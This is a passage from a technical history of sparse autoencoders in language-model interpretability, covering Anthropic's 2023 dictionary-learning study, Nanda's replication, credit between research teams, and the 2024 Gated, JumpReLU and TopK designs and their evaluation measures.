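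Anthropic's researchers conjectured that there is an ideal set of features in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary gives a coarser summary of it. On this view, choosing the right number of latents matters less than Sharkey and colleagues had thought, and low agreement between dictionaries of different sizes does not mean either is wrong. A coarser summary can even be more convenient. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent is active on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, while another is active on underscores and makes capitals more likely. Together they account for how the model writes names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. In a larger dictionary, both would split and the pattern would be harder to see.

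The conjecture is hard to test, however, because almost any disagreement between dictionaries could be attributed to feature splitting. The team also acknowledged that there might be no "correct number of features". In January 2024, a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread reported that newer work had also found interpretable features but no clear evidence that they were the true ones or that the list was complete.

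Comparing dictionaries of the same size avoids the problem of resolution. For the typical latent in the main dictionary, the closest match in the second transformer had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. So the latents were not just accidents of one training run. But the two transformers had the same design and were trained on the same text, so the dictionary could also be reproducible because it reflects that text.

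### Invited comments as review

Anthropic asked several outside researchers to comment on the study and published their comments beneath it. The idea came partly from Distill, where Chris Olah, who also worked on the study, had helped organise an experiment in public review. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presented six comments on a disputed paper about image classifiers, with the original authors' replies. Some commenters spent weeks on new experiments. Two who were initially sceptical rebuilt a central experiment and got the same result. Distill later concluded that reviewers work far harder when a paper matters to their field and their review will count as a contribution in its own right.

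The 2023 paper has only one comment under it, from Neel Nanda. Bricken and colleagues thank 15 people for detailed feedback, including four of the Pythia paper's five authors, but readers can't see what the others objected to or what changed as a result. As with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic had chosen people who already knew the work. Nanda had co-written its 2021 paper on transformers, but he also repeated the main experiment from the 2023 paper.

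### Nanda's replication

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda describes training autoencoders on a different one-layer model from Anthropic's, with 2,048 neurons and a different activation function. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 2 billion tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU. He released two of them, along with his code and a tutorial, so outsiders could inspect them while Anthropic's model and autoencoders were still private.

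He concluded that the core results seemed to hold up. The reconstruction recovered 92% of the loss. Replacing every activation with the layer's average, which carries no information about the input, recovered 25%. With that as the baseline instead of zero, his 92% becomes about 89%. Of the first eight latents he looked at, excluding the rarest, six seemed interpretable. One was active on phrases like "and I" and made "'ll" more likely. Eight is a tiny sample, and he said he had not studied the question rigorously.

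About 60% of Nanda's latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare latents formed a separate group from the rest and did not seem interpretable, and removing them all lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. Surprisingly, they all had nearly the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity to the group's average was above 0.95, and on one input 95% of them were active together. Their decoder directions, however, were scattered. A second autoencoder with a different random start learned almost the same encoder direction. Nanda took this as evidence that the direction was a real property of the language model, but he could not find out what it meant. When he prevented the autoencoder from using it, a new group formed around another direction.

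A reader suggested that these latents were dying. Training pushes a latent that does nothing useful to be active as rarely as possible, and there may be one best direction for that, which all such latents approach. They would die very slowly, because a latent's weights change only when it is active. Nanda found this persuasive. In February 2024 Anthropic gave a similar but more specific explanation. Some neurons in the language model are only ever weakly active. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed bias from its input, so for these neurons the encoder receives almost the same nonzero number every time. A latent that puts weight of the opposite sign on them gets a constant push towards zero. Dying latents keep these weights and lose the rest, so they end up pointing the same way.

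The shared direction was thus a real property of the model but not a feature in the intended sense. This should caution anyone who had used agreement between dictionaries as evidence, since thousands of latents here agreed across random starts and meant nothing. The account does not explain why Nanda saw the latents become more frequent late in training. If they were dying, they should have become steadily rarer.

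Nanda's ordinary latents had a median similarity of 0.5 between their encoder and decoder directions, which he took as evidence against tied weights. The directions might differ because the encoder has to detect one feature without responding to similar ones. If two features are 30 degrees apart, for example, an encoder that detects the first and ignores the second has to be at right angles to the second. This puts it 60 degrees from the first, a similarity of exactly 0.5. Anthropic had seen the same effect in its base64 latents, whose encoder directions were further apart from one another than their decoder directions were.

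Huben still saw an advantage in tied weights. Subtracting a tied latent's contribution from an activation and running the autoencoder again brings that latent to zero, so the effect of removing it is clear. With separate weights, the autoencoder reads a latent along one direction and writes it along another, so the same subtraction may not bring the latent to zero. He thought the available measures of interpretability were too crude to settle the matter.

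Nanda's last point also applies to Anthropic's study. In both models, the MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the layer's activations therefore can't affect its output to the stream, or the model's prediction. Training still penalises the autoencoder for failing to reconstruct them, so some of its latents may describe differences that have no effect on the prediction. Nanda suggested training on the layer's output instead, which would also make the autoencoder four times smaller, but he thought of this only after training his own.

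## Who was first, and how the two teams credited each other

Bricken and colleagues published their study 19 days after the preprint on Pythia, and both groups used a method that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had described on a forum almost ten months earlier. Academic researchers had applied dictionary learning to language before any of them. Faruqui and colleagues used it on word vectors in 2015, and Yun and colleagues used it on a transformer in 2021. The answer to "who was first" therefore depends on the claim:

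| Claim | Who has the best case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning on representations of language | Faruqui and colleagues for word vectors, Yun and colleagues for a transformer | 2015 and 2021 |
| Sparse autoencoders as the answer to superposition | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | December 2022 |
| Interpretable latents from a sparse autoencoder in a language model | Sharkey and colleagues again | 30 April 2023 |
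| A thorough demonstration | Bricken and colleagues | 4 October 2023 |

### Word vectors and an earlier transformer study

Most of the early work was on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. "Bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about money, whereas a transformer computes a new activation for every occurrence. According to Bricken and colleagues, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Arora and colleagues (2018) used sparse coding, a form of dictionary learning, to find linear structure in embeddings. Subramanian and colleagues (2018) did something similar with a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders had therefore been used on language for about four years when Sharkey and colleagues proposed them for superposition.

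These researchers had no network to explain. They could check whether a direction in an embedding table grouped related words, but the table computes nothing by itself, so removing the direction would have no effect to observe. In 2023, both teams removed directions in language models and observed which predictions changed.

Yun and colleagues (2021) came closest to the later work by applying dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues describe the result as an undercomplete basis, one with fewer directions than the stream has dimensions. If so, the 2021 work could not have tested the superposition hypothesis.

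Neither the interim report of December 2022 nor the slides of April 2023 cite any of these four papers. In the report, Sharkey and colleagues cited sparse coding work from 1996 to 2003, starting with Olshausen and Field. Anthropic's researchers praised Yun and colleagues in May 2023 and discussed all four papers in October. They also had Bruno Olshausen comment on their draft. Someone who read only the first forum posts could easily have concluded that nobody had tried the approach on language before.

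### Autoencoders as the answer to superposition

Elhage and colleagues recommended dictionary learning in September 2022 as one of three strategies against superposition. Three months later, Sharkey and colleagues responded with a specific algorithm and evidence that it worked on toy data. Anthropic doesn't dispute that they were first. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey's team "deserve credit" for focusing on the autoencoder when Anthropic was exploring it as only one of several approaches.

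But Anthropic had been trying autoencoders too. Tristan Hume, who led an early version of its project, commented under the December post that his team had recently been working on "very similar things" and was also training autoencoders by gradient descent to find sparse codes. The details he gave make this credible. His team measured recovery by the distance between vectors instead of the angle, initialised the dictionary in its own way, and had tried artificial data and small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers also recalled starting with an MNIST model because they expected it to be easier than a language model.

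Hume also listed what was new to his team in the work of Sharkey and colleagues. His team had not looked at any of the three signs they proposed for choosing a dictionary's size, and its artificial features had all been uncorrelated and equally common.

The two groups had been in contact before the post appeared. Sharkey and colleagues thank four people for comments, and the first is Trenton Bricken, whose employer they don't give. Bricken was later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to that paper's statement of contributions, he was the first to implement sparse autoencoders for the project and argued for using them. The statement gives no date, so it's unclear whether he had already done this when he read the draft.

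He could certainly have thought of it without the draft. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), describes experiments in which adding noise during training was enough to make an autoencoder's activity sparse. Those autoencoders had 10,000 neurons and reconstructed small colour images. Sharkey and colleagues knew this research, and their experiment with noise followed up a 2022 paper by Bricken and others. By December, ideas had already passed between the two teams in both directions.

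The best dated evidence of Anthropic's own work is its *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Bricken and six others reported that they were now concentrating on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large study. They thanked Sharkey and colleagues for helpful comments. Inspecting some of their sparse decompositions had led them to simple hypotheses, but they were not persuaded that they had found more than "a convenient lens".

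In May they had not yet settled on the autoencoder. Their latest toy experiments used a classical method that alternates between finding sparse coefficients for a fixed dictionary and finding the best dictionary for those coefficients. They checked the results with MMCS, the similarity measure from the December post, and credited Sharkey and colleagues for it. In a separate note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah listed worries about classical methods and wrote that these pointed towards "the kind of sparse autoencoder setup explored by Sharkey et al." But they had found autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings, and hoped for a method that combined the advantages of both.

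Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) does not mention dictionary learning. It covers memorisation in toy models, attention heads, and which features would matter most for safety. So the monthly updates don't show when or why Anthropic chose the autoencoder over the classical methods. That summer, Cunningham, Smith and Huben were posting results every few weeks.

Anthropic's team probably began using autoencoders without help from Conjecture, since Hume could describe so much of the team's own methods. But the December post seems likely to have had some influence on the team's final choice. Five months after it appeared, Anthropic's researchers were measuring their dictionaries with its metric and said their doubts pointed towards its setup.

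### The first interpretable latents

If any kind of dictionary learning counts, Yun and colleagues were the first to find interpretable directions in a transformer. Anthropic wrote in May 2023 that they had recovered many interpretable features from the residual stream.

The earliest published examples of sparse autoencoder latents, such as one for the period after "Mr", are in slides that Sharkey posted on 30 April 2023. Sharkey and colleagues had done most of this work in January and February. Anthropic made its remark about simple hypotheses in May but gave no examples. The slides are weak evidence because the model was tiny and nobody had tested the labels. Smith's post of 5 July on Pythia-70M is a stronger candidate if the model has to be one that other people used. Twelve days later, in *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, Cunningham added the comparison with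 neurons and other directions that Sharkey and colleagues had left for later.

Bricken and colleagues don't mention the labelled latents from April in their history of the method. They go from the December result to the June replications and then to Smith, whose latents they say "appear interpretable". They may have thought that ten slides were too minor to discuss. But a reader who relies on their account will date the first interpretable latents about two months late and credit them to Smith alone.

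### The first thorough demonstration

Cunningham and colleagues' paper is dated 15 September 2023, and the other team's is dated 4 October. Cunningham and colleagues also studied larger language models, compared their latents with four alternatives, and tested effects on the output. If a demonstration needs only baselines and some causal evidence, theirs came first.

Bricken and colleagues were arguably more thorough. They set out to give "a detailed demonstration of a sparse autoencoder compellingly succeeding", and they ran several checks that the Pythia study lacked, such as blind ratings, a scrambled model and a second transformer. But their subject was much narrower, a one-layer model. Someone who wanted to know whether the method worked on an ordinary language model would have learned more from Cunningham and colleagues.

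The two studies came out nineteen days apart, too close together for one to be a reply to the other, and each team already knew what the other was doing. Bricken had replicated the toy result by June, and Cunningham and Smith mentioned his replication in theirs. Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart gave Anthropic detailed comments on its draft. Sharkey, the fifth author of the Pythia paper, is not among the people Anthropic thanked for such comments, although he and his colleagues had commented on Anthropic's work by May.

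### Three accounts of the same year

Everyone who has described how the work spread took part in it. Bricken and colleagues write that the outside researchers who posted the forum reports "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Taken literally, this means only that the outsiders worked independently of Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues don't claim that Anthropic also worked independently of the outsiders, and they describe their own autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's. They also call the outside work a parallel investigation by "our colleagues Cunningham et al." and treat the December post as part of it, although Cunningham was not one of the post's authors.

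Huben wrote *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* three days after Anthropic's paper appeared. He said both teams had followed the lead of the December post, but that he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He also believed both teams had been pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work. Any such surprise must have come well before publication, because Hume had described Anthropic's experiments under the post that Huben's team was building on.

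Sharkey later described the two papers as parallel works that used the method identified in his post, or a slight modification of it. This account gives the post a larger role than Anthropic's does. But Sharkey also estimated that the post saved the field at most four months, which implies, consistent with Hume's comment, that others would soon have found the method anyway.

The accounts therefore agree that Anthropic's work on toy models prompted the December post, that Sharkey and colleagues were the first to publish on autoencoders for superposition, and that the two 2023 studies took place at the same time. The accounts differ on how much the post influenced Anthropic's choice of method, a question only Anthropic's researchers could answer.

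Two groups tried autoencoders at about the same time, but both had started from the same Anthropic paper and had exchanged comments from the beginning. A reader of Huben's comparison saw a case of multiple discovery, with many teams racing for easy results, and concluded that no single team was critical. That is partly right, but the two groups' agreement is weaker evidence that others would have reached the idea independently than if they had worked without contact or a shared source. It is also weaker as replication, although the teams used different models and wrote their own code.

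Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also wrongly say that Sharkey and colleagues used "a one-layer transformer". The model in the interim report had six layers, as did the much smaller one in the April slides. The mistake may have arisen because Anthropic's own model had one layer, or because the main plots in the interim report came from a single layer. It matters a little for credit because it makes the earlier experiment look more like Anthropic's than it was. It does not seem intended to diminish the other team, since in the same passage Bricken and colleagues are generous about Cunningham's July comparison, which they summarise as showing that latents were substantially more interpretable than neurons.

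People soon began to misremember the order. A LessWrong reviewer seems at first to have described the December post, or the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that the timing made this impossible. The reviewer apologised, said they now found the post more impressive, and rewrote the review to call it an early paper that "Anthropic then built on". The new version has the dates right, but the reviewer was more confident than Huben that Anthropic had built on the earlier work.

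### How later papers cite the three works

Researchers now often cite the forum post, which had no formal review, together with the conference paper and the lab article. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites Elhage and colleagues, then Sharkey, Cunningham and Bricken, for the aim of separating a network's representations into interpretable features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also cites the three together as early work.

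However, citing the three works together credits them all with the same result. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites all three for the claim that early work had shown that sparse dictionaries can disentangle superposed representations and isolate coherent concepts. This fairly describes the two 2023 studies, within their limits, but Sharkey and colleagues had shown it only for artificial data in 2022.

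The academic predecessors appear less consistently. Some recent conference papers begin their history of the method with Faruqui, Arora and Yun, while others start with the two works of 2023 and mention neither the predecessors nor the December post there.

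## Larger models and shared measures of reconstruction, 2024

The largest language model in the two studies of 2023 had 410 million parameters. In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Some of the researchers were the same as before, including Hoagy Cunningham, who had moved to Anthropic, and Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who were at DeepMind. OpenAI and DeepMind also redesigned the autoencoder to avoid side effects of the L1 penalty. To show that a new design was better, researchers needed measures that any team could compute on any model, and they mostly settled on plotting sparsity against reconstruction quality.

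### L0 and loss recovered

Bricken and colleagues had found no single measure of a dictionary's quality that satisfied them. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues plotted two of that study's measures, L0 and loss recovered, against each other in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Loss recovered, as before, is the share of the language model's performance that remains when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction, where 0% is its performance with those activations set to zero.

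Improving one of the two measures tends to worsen the other, as three autoencoders from Anthropic's April 2024 update illustrate. Each had 131,072 latents and took the residual stream of a four-layer transformer as input. They differed only in the penalty coefficient α.

| α | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 84% |

None of these three is simply better than the others. To compare two designs, researchers therefore train several autoencoders of each kind with different penalties and draw a curve through each design's results. A design is better if it reconstructs more accurately at every L0.

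The curves can show what looks like a large gain in sparsity when the training loss has hardly changed. In one case Anthropic described, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

A more serious problem with loss recovered is that it depends heavily on how much the loss rises when the activations are set to zero. If a model's loss is 2.0, and rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and to 12 with the activations set to zero, the loss recovered is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2), or 98%. If zeroing the activations had raised the loss only to 2.5, the same reconstruction would have scored 60%. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss a great deal, because everything the earlier layers have computed passes through it.

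The percentage of loss recovered can be misleading. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI's largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues thought this comparison was the more natural measure. By July, in *Jumping Ahead*, DeepMind's Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) were using the plain increase in loss as their main measure of reconstruction.

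### Shrinkage

A reader of the interim report of December 2022 had thought that an L1 penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction. Sharkey's comment that the penalty makes autoencoders undershoot changed the reader's mind, and the reader replied with a small example. Imagine an autoencoder with one latent that has to rebuild the number 2. Its loss is the squared error plus the size of its output x:

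(x − 2)² + x

This loss is lowest at x = 1.5, where its slope, 2(x − 2) + 1, is zero. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 at the correct answer, x = 2. Training therefore makes the output too small, even though the autoencoder could rebuild the number perfectly.

With a penalty coefficient α, the best output for a target a is a − α/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, which hardly affects strong activations but can reduce weak ones to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured this effect in real autoencoders by finding the factor γ for which dividing the reconstructions by γ makes them most accurate. In the reader's example, γ is 0.75. For ordinary autoencoders on a one-layer model, γ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew.

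### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

An ordinary encoder uses one number to set both whether a latent is on and how strongly. A penalty helps by keeping most latents off, but it also distorts the strength of those that are on. All three new designs set these two things separately.

In a Gated autoencoder, each latent has a direction w and two readings along it:

gate = w·x + b₁  
strength = s(w·x) + b₂

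The latent's activation is ReLU(strength) if the gate is above zero, and zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. An on-or-off gate provides no gradient to train on, so training adds a second task, which is to reconstruct the model's activation from the positive gate values alone. This task uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it can't distort the dictionary.

A JumpReLU autoencoder has a single reading z for each latent and a learned threshold θ:

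JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

A Gated autoencoder uses the same direction to determine whether a latent is active and how strongly, so it computes a function of the same form as a JumpReLU autoencoder. The two designs differ in training. For JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty of α for each active latent, which is the same whether the activation is 1 or 100.

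Earlier teams had avoided this penalty because the number of active latents changes in jumps. A tiny change in the threshold θ usually changes nothing for a given input, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss does change smoothly. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off on inputs where its reading was just above θ, which lowers the penalty by α for each such input and usually makes the reconstruction a little worse. The training procedure estimates the net effect on the loss from inputs whose readings fall in a narrow window around the threshold, using a straight-through estimator.

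TopK, which Gao and colleagues took from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, is simpler. The encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. Because k fixes L0 in advance, training needs no sparsity penalty. It minimises the squared error plus a term that keeps latents from dying.

The five directions in a plane described at the start of this history show the difference. A unit input along one direction gives a reading of 1 on that direction and 0.31 on each of its two neighbours.

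| Activation rule | Correct latent | Each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU without a bias | 1 | 0.31 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike a ReLU with a bias, JumpReLU and TopK remove the interference without changing the correct reading. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, which Gao and colleagues called "likely suboptimal". With k = 1, it would drop a real feature whenever two were present. JumpReLU lets the number of latents vary from token to token.

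### Whether the new designs were better

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Training a Gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more compute than training an ordinary one, so they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The Gated autoencoders still reconstructed better at any L0, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Their γ was about 1, which means their reconstructions were not systematically too small.

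Shrinkage was only a small part of the problem. When the DeepMind team froze an ordinary autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each latent, the shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap to the Gated autoencoder remained. Gao and colleagues kept an ordinary autoencoder's choice of active latents and looked for the best strengths, which closed only part of the gap to TopK. The L1 penalty had apparently also led the autoencoders to learn worse directions or choose worse latents.

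Part of the gap may arise because L0 counts an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 10, and ordinary autoencoders tend to have many weak activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that deleting these after training might make the ordinary autoencoders look better. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and applying a threshold afterwards was sometimes more efficient than training with a strong penalty.

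The new designs differed less from one another. Gao and colleagues concluded that TopK was best overall, though Gated autoencoders were about as good on squared error. A month later, *Jumping Ahead* reported that JumpReLU was at least as good as TopK and consistently better than Gated on Gemma 2 9B. The DeepMind team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement". Each team's newest design did well in its own comparison.

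Human raters found little difference in interpretability between the designs. In the Gated study, raters who did not know which autoencoder a latent came from judged 342 latents on a scale from 0 to 2. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents and rated all three new designs about equally. A better curve therefore meant that an autoencoder needed fewer active latents for the same quality of reconstruction, but there was no firm evidence that those latents were more interpretable.

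JumpReLU and TopK also produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000, or up to 79 latents. If 79 latents were each active on a tenth of tokens, they would add about eight to L0, which was below 100 in these autoencoders.

### Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2

| | Anthropic, May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | DeepMind, August 2024 |
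|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and parts of 27B) |
| Site | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | Three sites in every layer of 2B and 9B |
| Largest dictionary | 34 million latents | 16 million latents | 1 million latents |
| Design | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK | JumpReLU |

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) kept the older design in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with a small change to the penalty. Their three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from roughly 2% to 35% to 65%, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million live ones.

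Many of these latents were far more abstract than the ones from 2023. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also in images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held this latent at ten times its maximum value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another responded to many kinds of programming error. Holding it at a high value made Claude predict an error message for correct code, and a strongly negative value made Claude predict what faulty code would have printed without the bug. Templeton and colleagues chose these examples for their clarity, but they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly easier to explain.

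Templeton and colleagues also asked how complete the dictionary was. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was in the training text. With 12 million live latents, a concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens had about an even chance of having one. For a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens, the same chance would require about a billion live latents. A concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together are enough to identify New York City. Still, the researchers thought they were probably short of a full list of features by orders of magnitude, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training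 Claude had. Sharkey and colleagues had raised the same concern in December 2022 on much weaker evidence.

OpenAI had more success with dead latents. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. They set each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction at the start of training, and added a loss term that used dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 autoencoder were dead after training on 40 billion tokens.

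Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the squared error depends on the number of latents n and the number active k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always predicting the average activation would give an error of 1. With k = 128, going from 1 million latents to 16 million lowers the error from about 0.28 to 0.23. The second term doesn't depend on n, so if the formula holds for larger dictionaries, adding latents would never bring the error below about 0.18. Gao and colleagues had not been sure beforehand that there would be such a limit. They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can describe.

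In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders (over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity) for other researchers to use. The autoencoders have more than 30 million latents in total, and each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of disk space, resources that few university groups had. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their largest dictionaries on proprietary models, so outsiders could not run the same experiments on those models.

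Researchers can also use these autoencoders on chat models. When Lieberum and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its chat version, the loss rose only slightly more than it did with autoencoders trained on the chat version itself. The reconstructions were worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary debates, perhaps because the training text was mostly English.

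### OpenAI's other measures of quality

Gao and colleagues argued that accurate reconstruction with few active latents is not enough. In the extreme case, an unlimited dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, without explaining anything. They therefore proposed several further measures and tested them mostly on GPT-2 small.

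Probe loss measures whether a dictionary contains the features researchers would expect in a good one. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or the language of a text. For each task they found the single latent that best predicted the answer and recorded the cross-entropy of its predictions. TopK dictionaries generally did better than ReLU ones, and both did much better than the coordinates of the residual stream. The measure takes little compute, but it depends on the researchers guessing correctly which features a model is likely to have.

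For explainability, Gao and colleagues wanted explanations with high recall, meaning they miss few of a latent's activations, and high precision, meaning few of the activations they predict are false. OpenAI's 2023 score mostly rewards recall. For example, one latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" scored well despite its many false predictions. Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they used a simpler program called Neuron to Graph. It takes a text that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still does so, and tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced. This produces patterns such as a particular word after any other word. For TopK latents, these patterns had over 1.5 times the recall of those for comparable ReLU latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision. The program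 can express only very simple patterns, so a low score may mean that a latent is complex rather than meaningless.

Explanation reconstruction measures both how well latents can be explained and how much of the language model's performance those explanations preserve. Researchers predict each latent's activation from its explanation alone, decode the predictions into a model activation, and measure how well the model then predicts text. A dictionary does badly if its latents are hard to explain, or if they are easy to explain but leave out most of what matters. Although the explanations were simple patterns, GPT-2 still predicted text better with them than is possible from pairs of adjacent tokens alone.

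Ablation sparsity measures whether removing a latent changes the scores of a few possible next tokens or of nearly all of them. If v is the list of changes, the effective number of tokens affected is

(‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)²

For four tokens, the measure is 1 if the changes are (1, 0, 0, 0) and 4 if they are (1, 1, 1, 1). Dividing by the number of tokens gives 25% and 100%. By this measure, latents affected about 10 to 14% of the outputs, and coordinates of the residual stream affected about 60%.

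Dictionaries with more latents generally did better on all of these measures. Allowing more active latents (a larger k) improved probe loss and ablation sparsity but made the latents harder to explain, so the best k depends on the dictionary's intended use. Gao and colleagues also said that many latents, especially those for GPT-4, were still not monosemantic enough when judged by random activations instead of the strongest. Two months later, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. Some researchers were by then turning to board-game models, where they knew which features to expect.

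### Errors that do more harm than random ones

In March 2024, before any of the new designs appeared, Wes Gurnee had reported on the Alignment Forum that the size of a reconstruction error is not enough to predict its effects. He used ordinary L1 autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each activation x and its reconstruction x̂, he picked a random point as far from x as x̂ was. He then ran the model with each replacement and measured how much its predictions changed, over 2 million tokens.

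In every layer, the autoencoder's errors changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did. The KL divergence from the model's normal output was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. The accumulation of errors over a passage did not explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7 for autoencoders on attention layers. Gurnee did not know the cause, and he worried that reducing squared error further might not make reconstructions more faithful to the model.

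One possible explanation is that random errors are unusually harmless. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random error may fall mostly along directions that the model hardly uses. Jack Lindsey pointed this out in Anthropic's update a month later. He was comparing the removal of a latent with a random change of the same size, and he added stricter comparisons for this reason. If so, Gurnee's ratio exaggerates how strange the autoencoder's errors are, although the errors are just as damaging.

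Gao and colleagues' results partly address his worry about squared error. Among autoencoders with the same L0, larger dictionaries had smaller squared errors, and the damage to the model's predictions fell regularly with the error. But at the same squared error, TopK autoencoders did less damage than other designs, so the kind of error matters as well as its size.

A preprint of October 2024, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the errors consist of. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. The text that larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly was mostly the same as for smaller ones. The preprint proposes that the predictable part includes features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and that much of the rest is "introduced error" created by the autoencoder itself. In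 support of this, the unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. If the explanation is right, larger dictionaries would remove only part of the error, which fits the floor in OpenAI's formula.

### The designs in use in 2025 and 2026

Plain ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty remain the usual textbook example, but thresholds and TopK became common in research. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which compares latents with neurons as units of analysis, uses JumpReLU with a penalty on L0. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses TopK with k = 64 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. To reduce the loss of performance, it adapts the language model to the autoencoder.

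By January 2025 Anthropic had also switched to JumpReLU, with a different penalty from DeepMind's. The penalty for each latent is proportional to tanh(4c), where c is the activation. The tanh term is 0.38 for an activation of 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for any activation above 1, so strong activations are penalized hardly more than moderate ones. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues had tried a tanh penalty with the older design. They rejected it because it improved the measured trade-off but made the latents less interpretable, and they did not know why. Anthropic did not explain in the 2025 note what had changed. The 2025 method also slightly pushes inactive latents towards becoming active, which Anthropic found very helpful against dead latents.

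In 2025, Google released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to DeepMind's suite that covers all models in the newer Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. A transcoder also has a sparse hidden layer, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so researchers can use it to follow a computation through the layer. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2.

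## Forum posts, lab threads and conference papers after 2023

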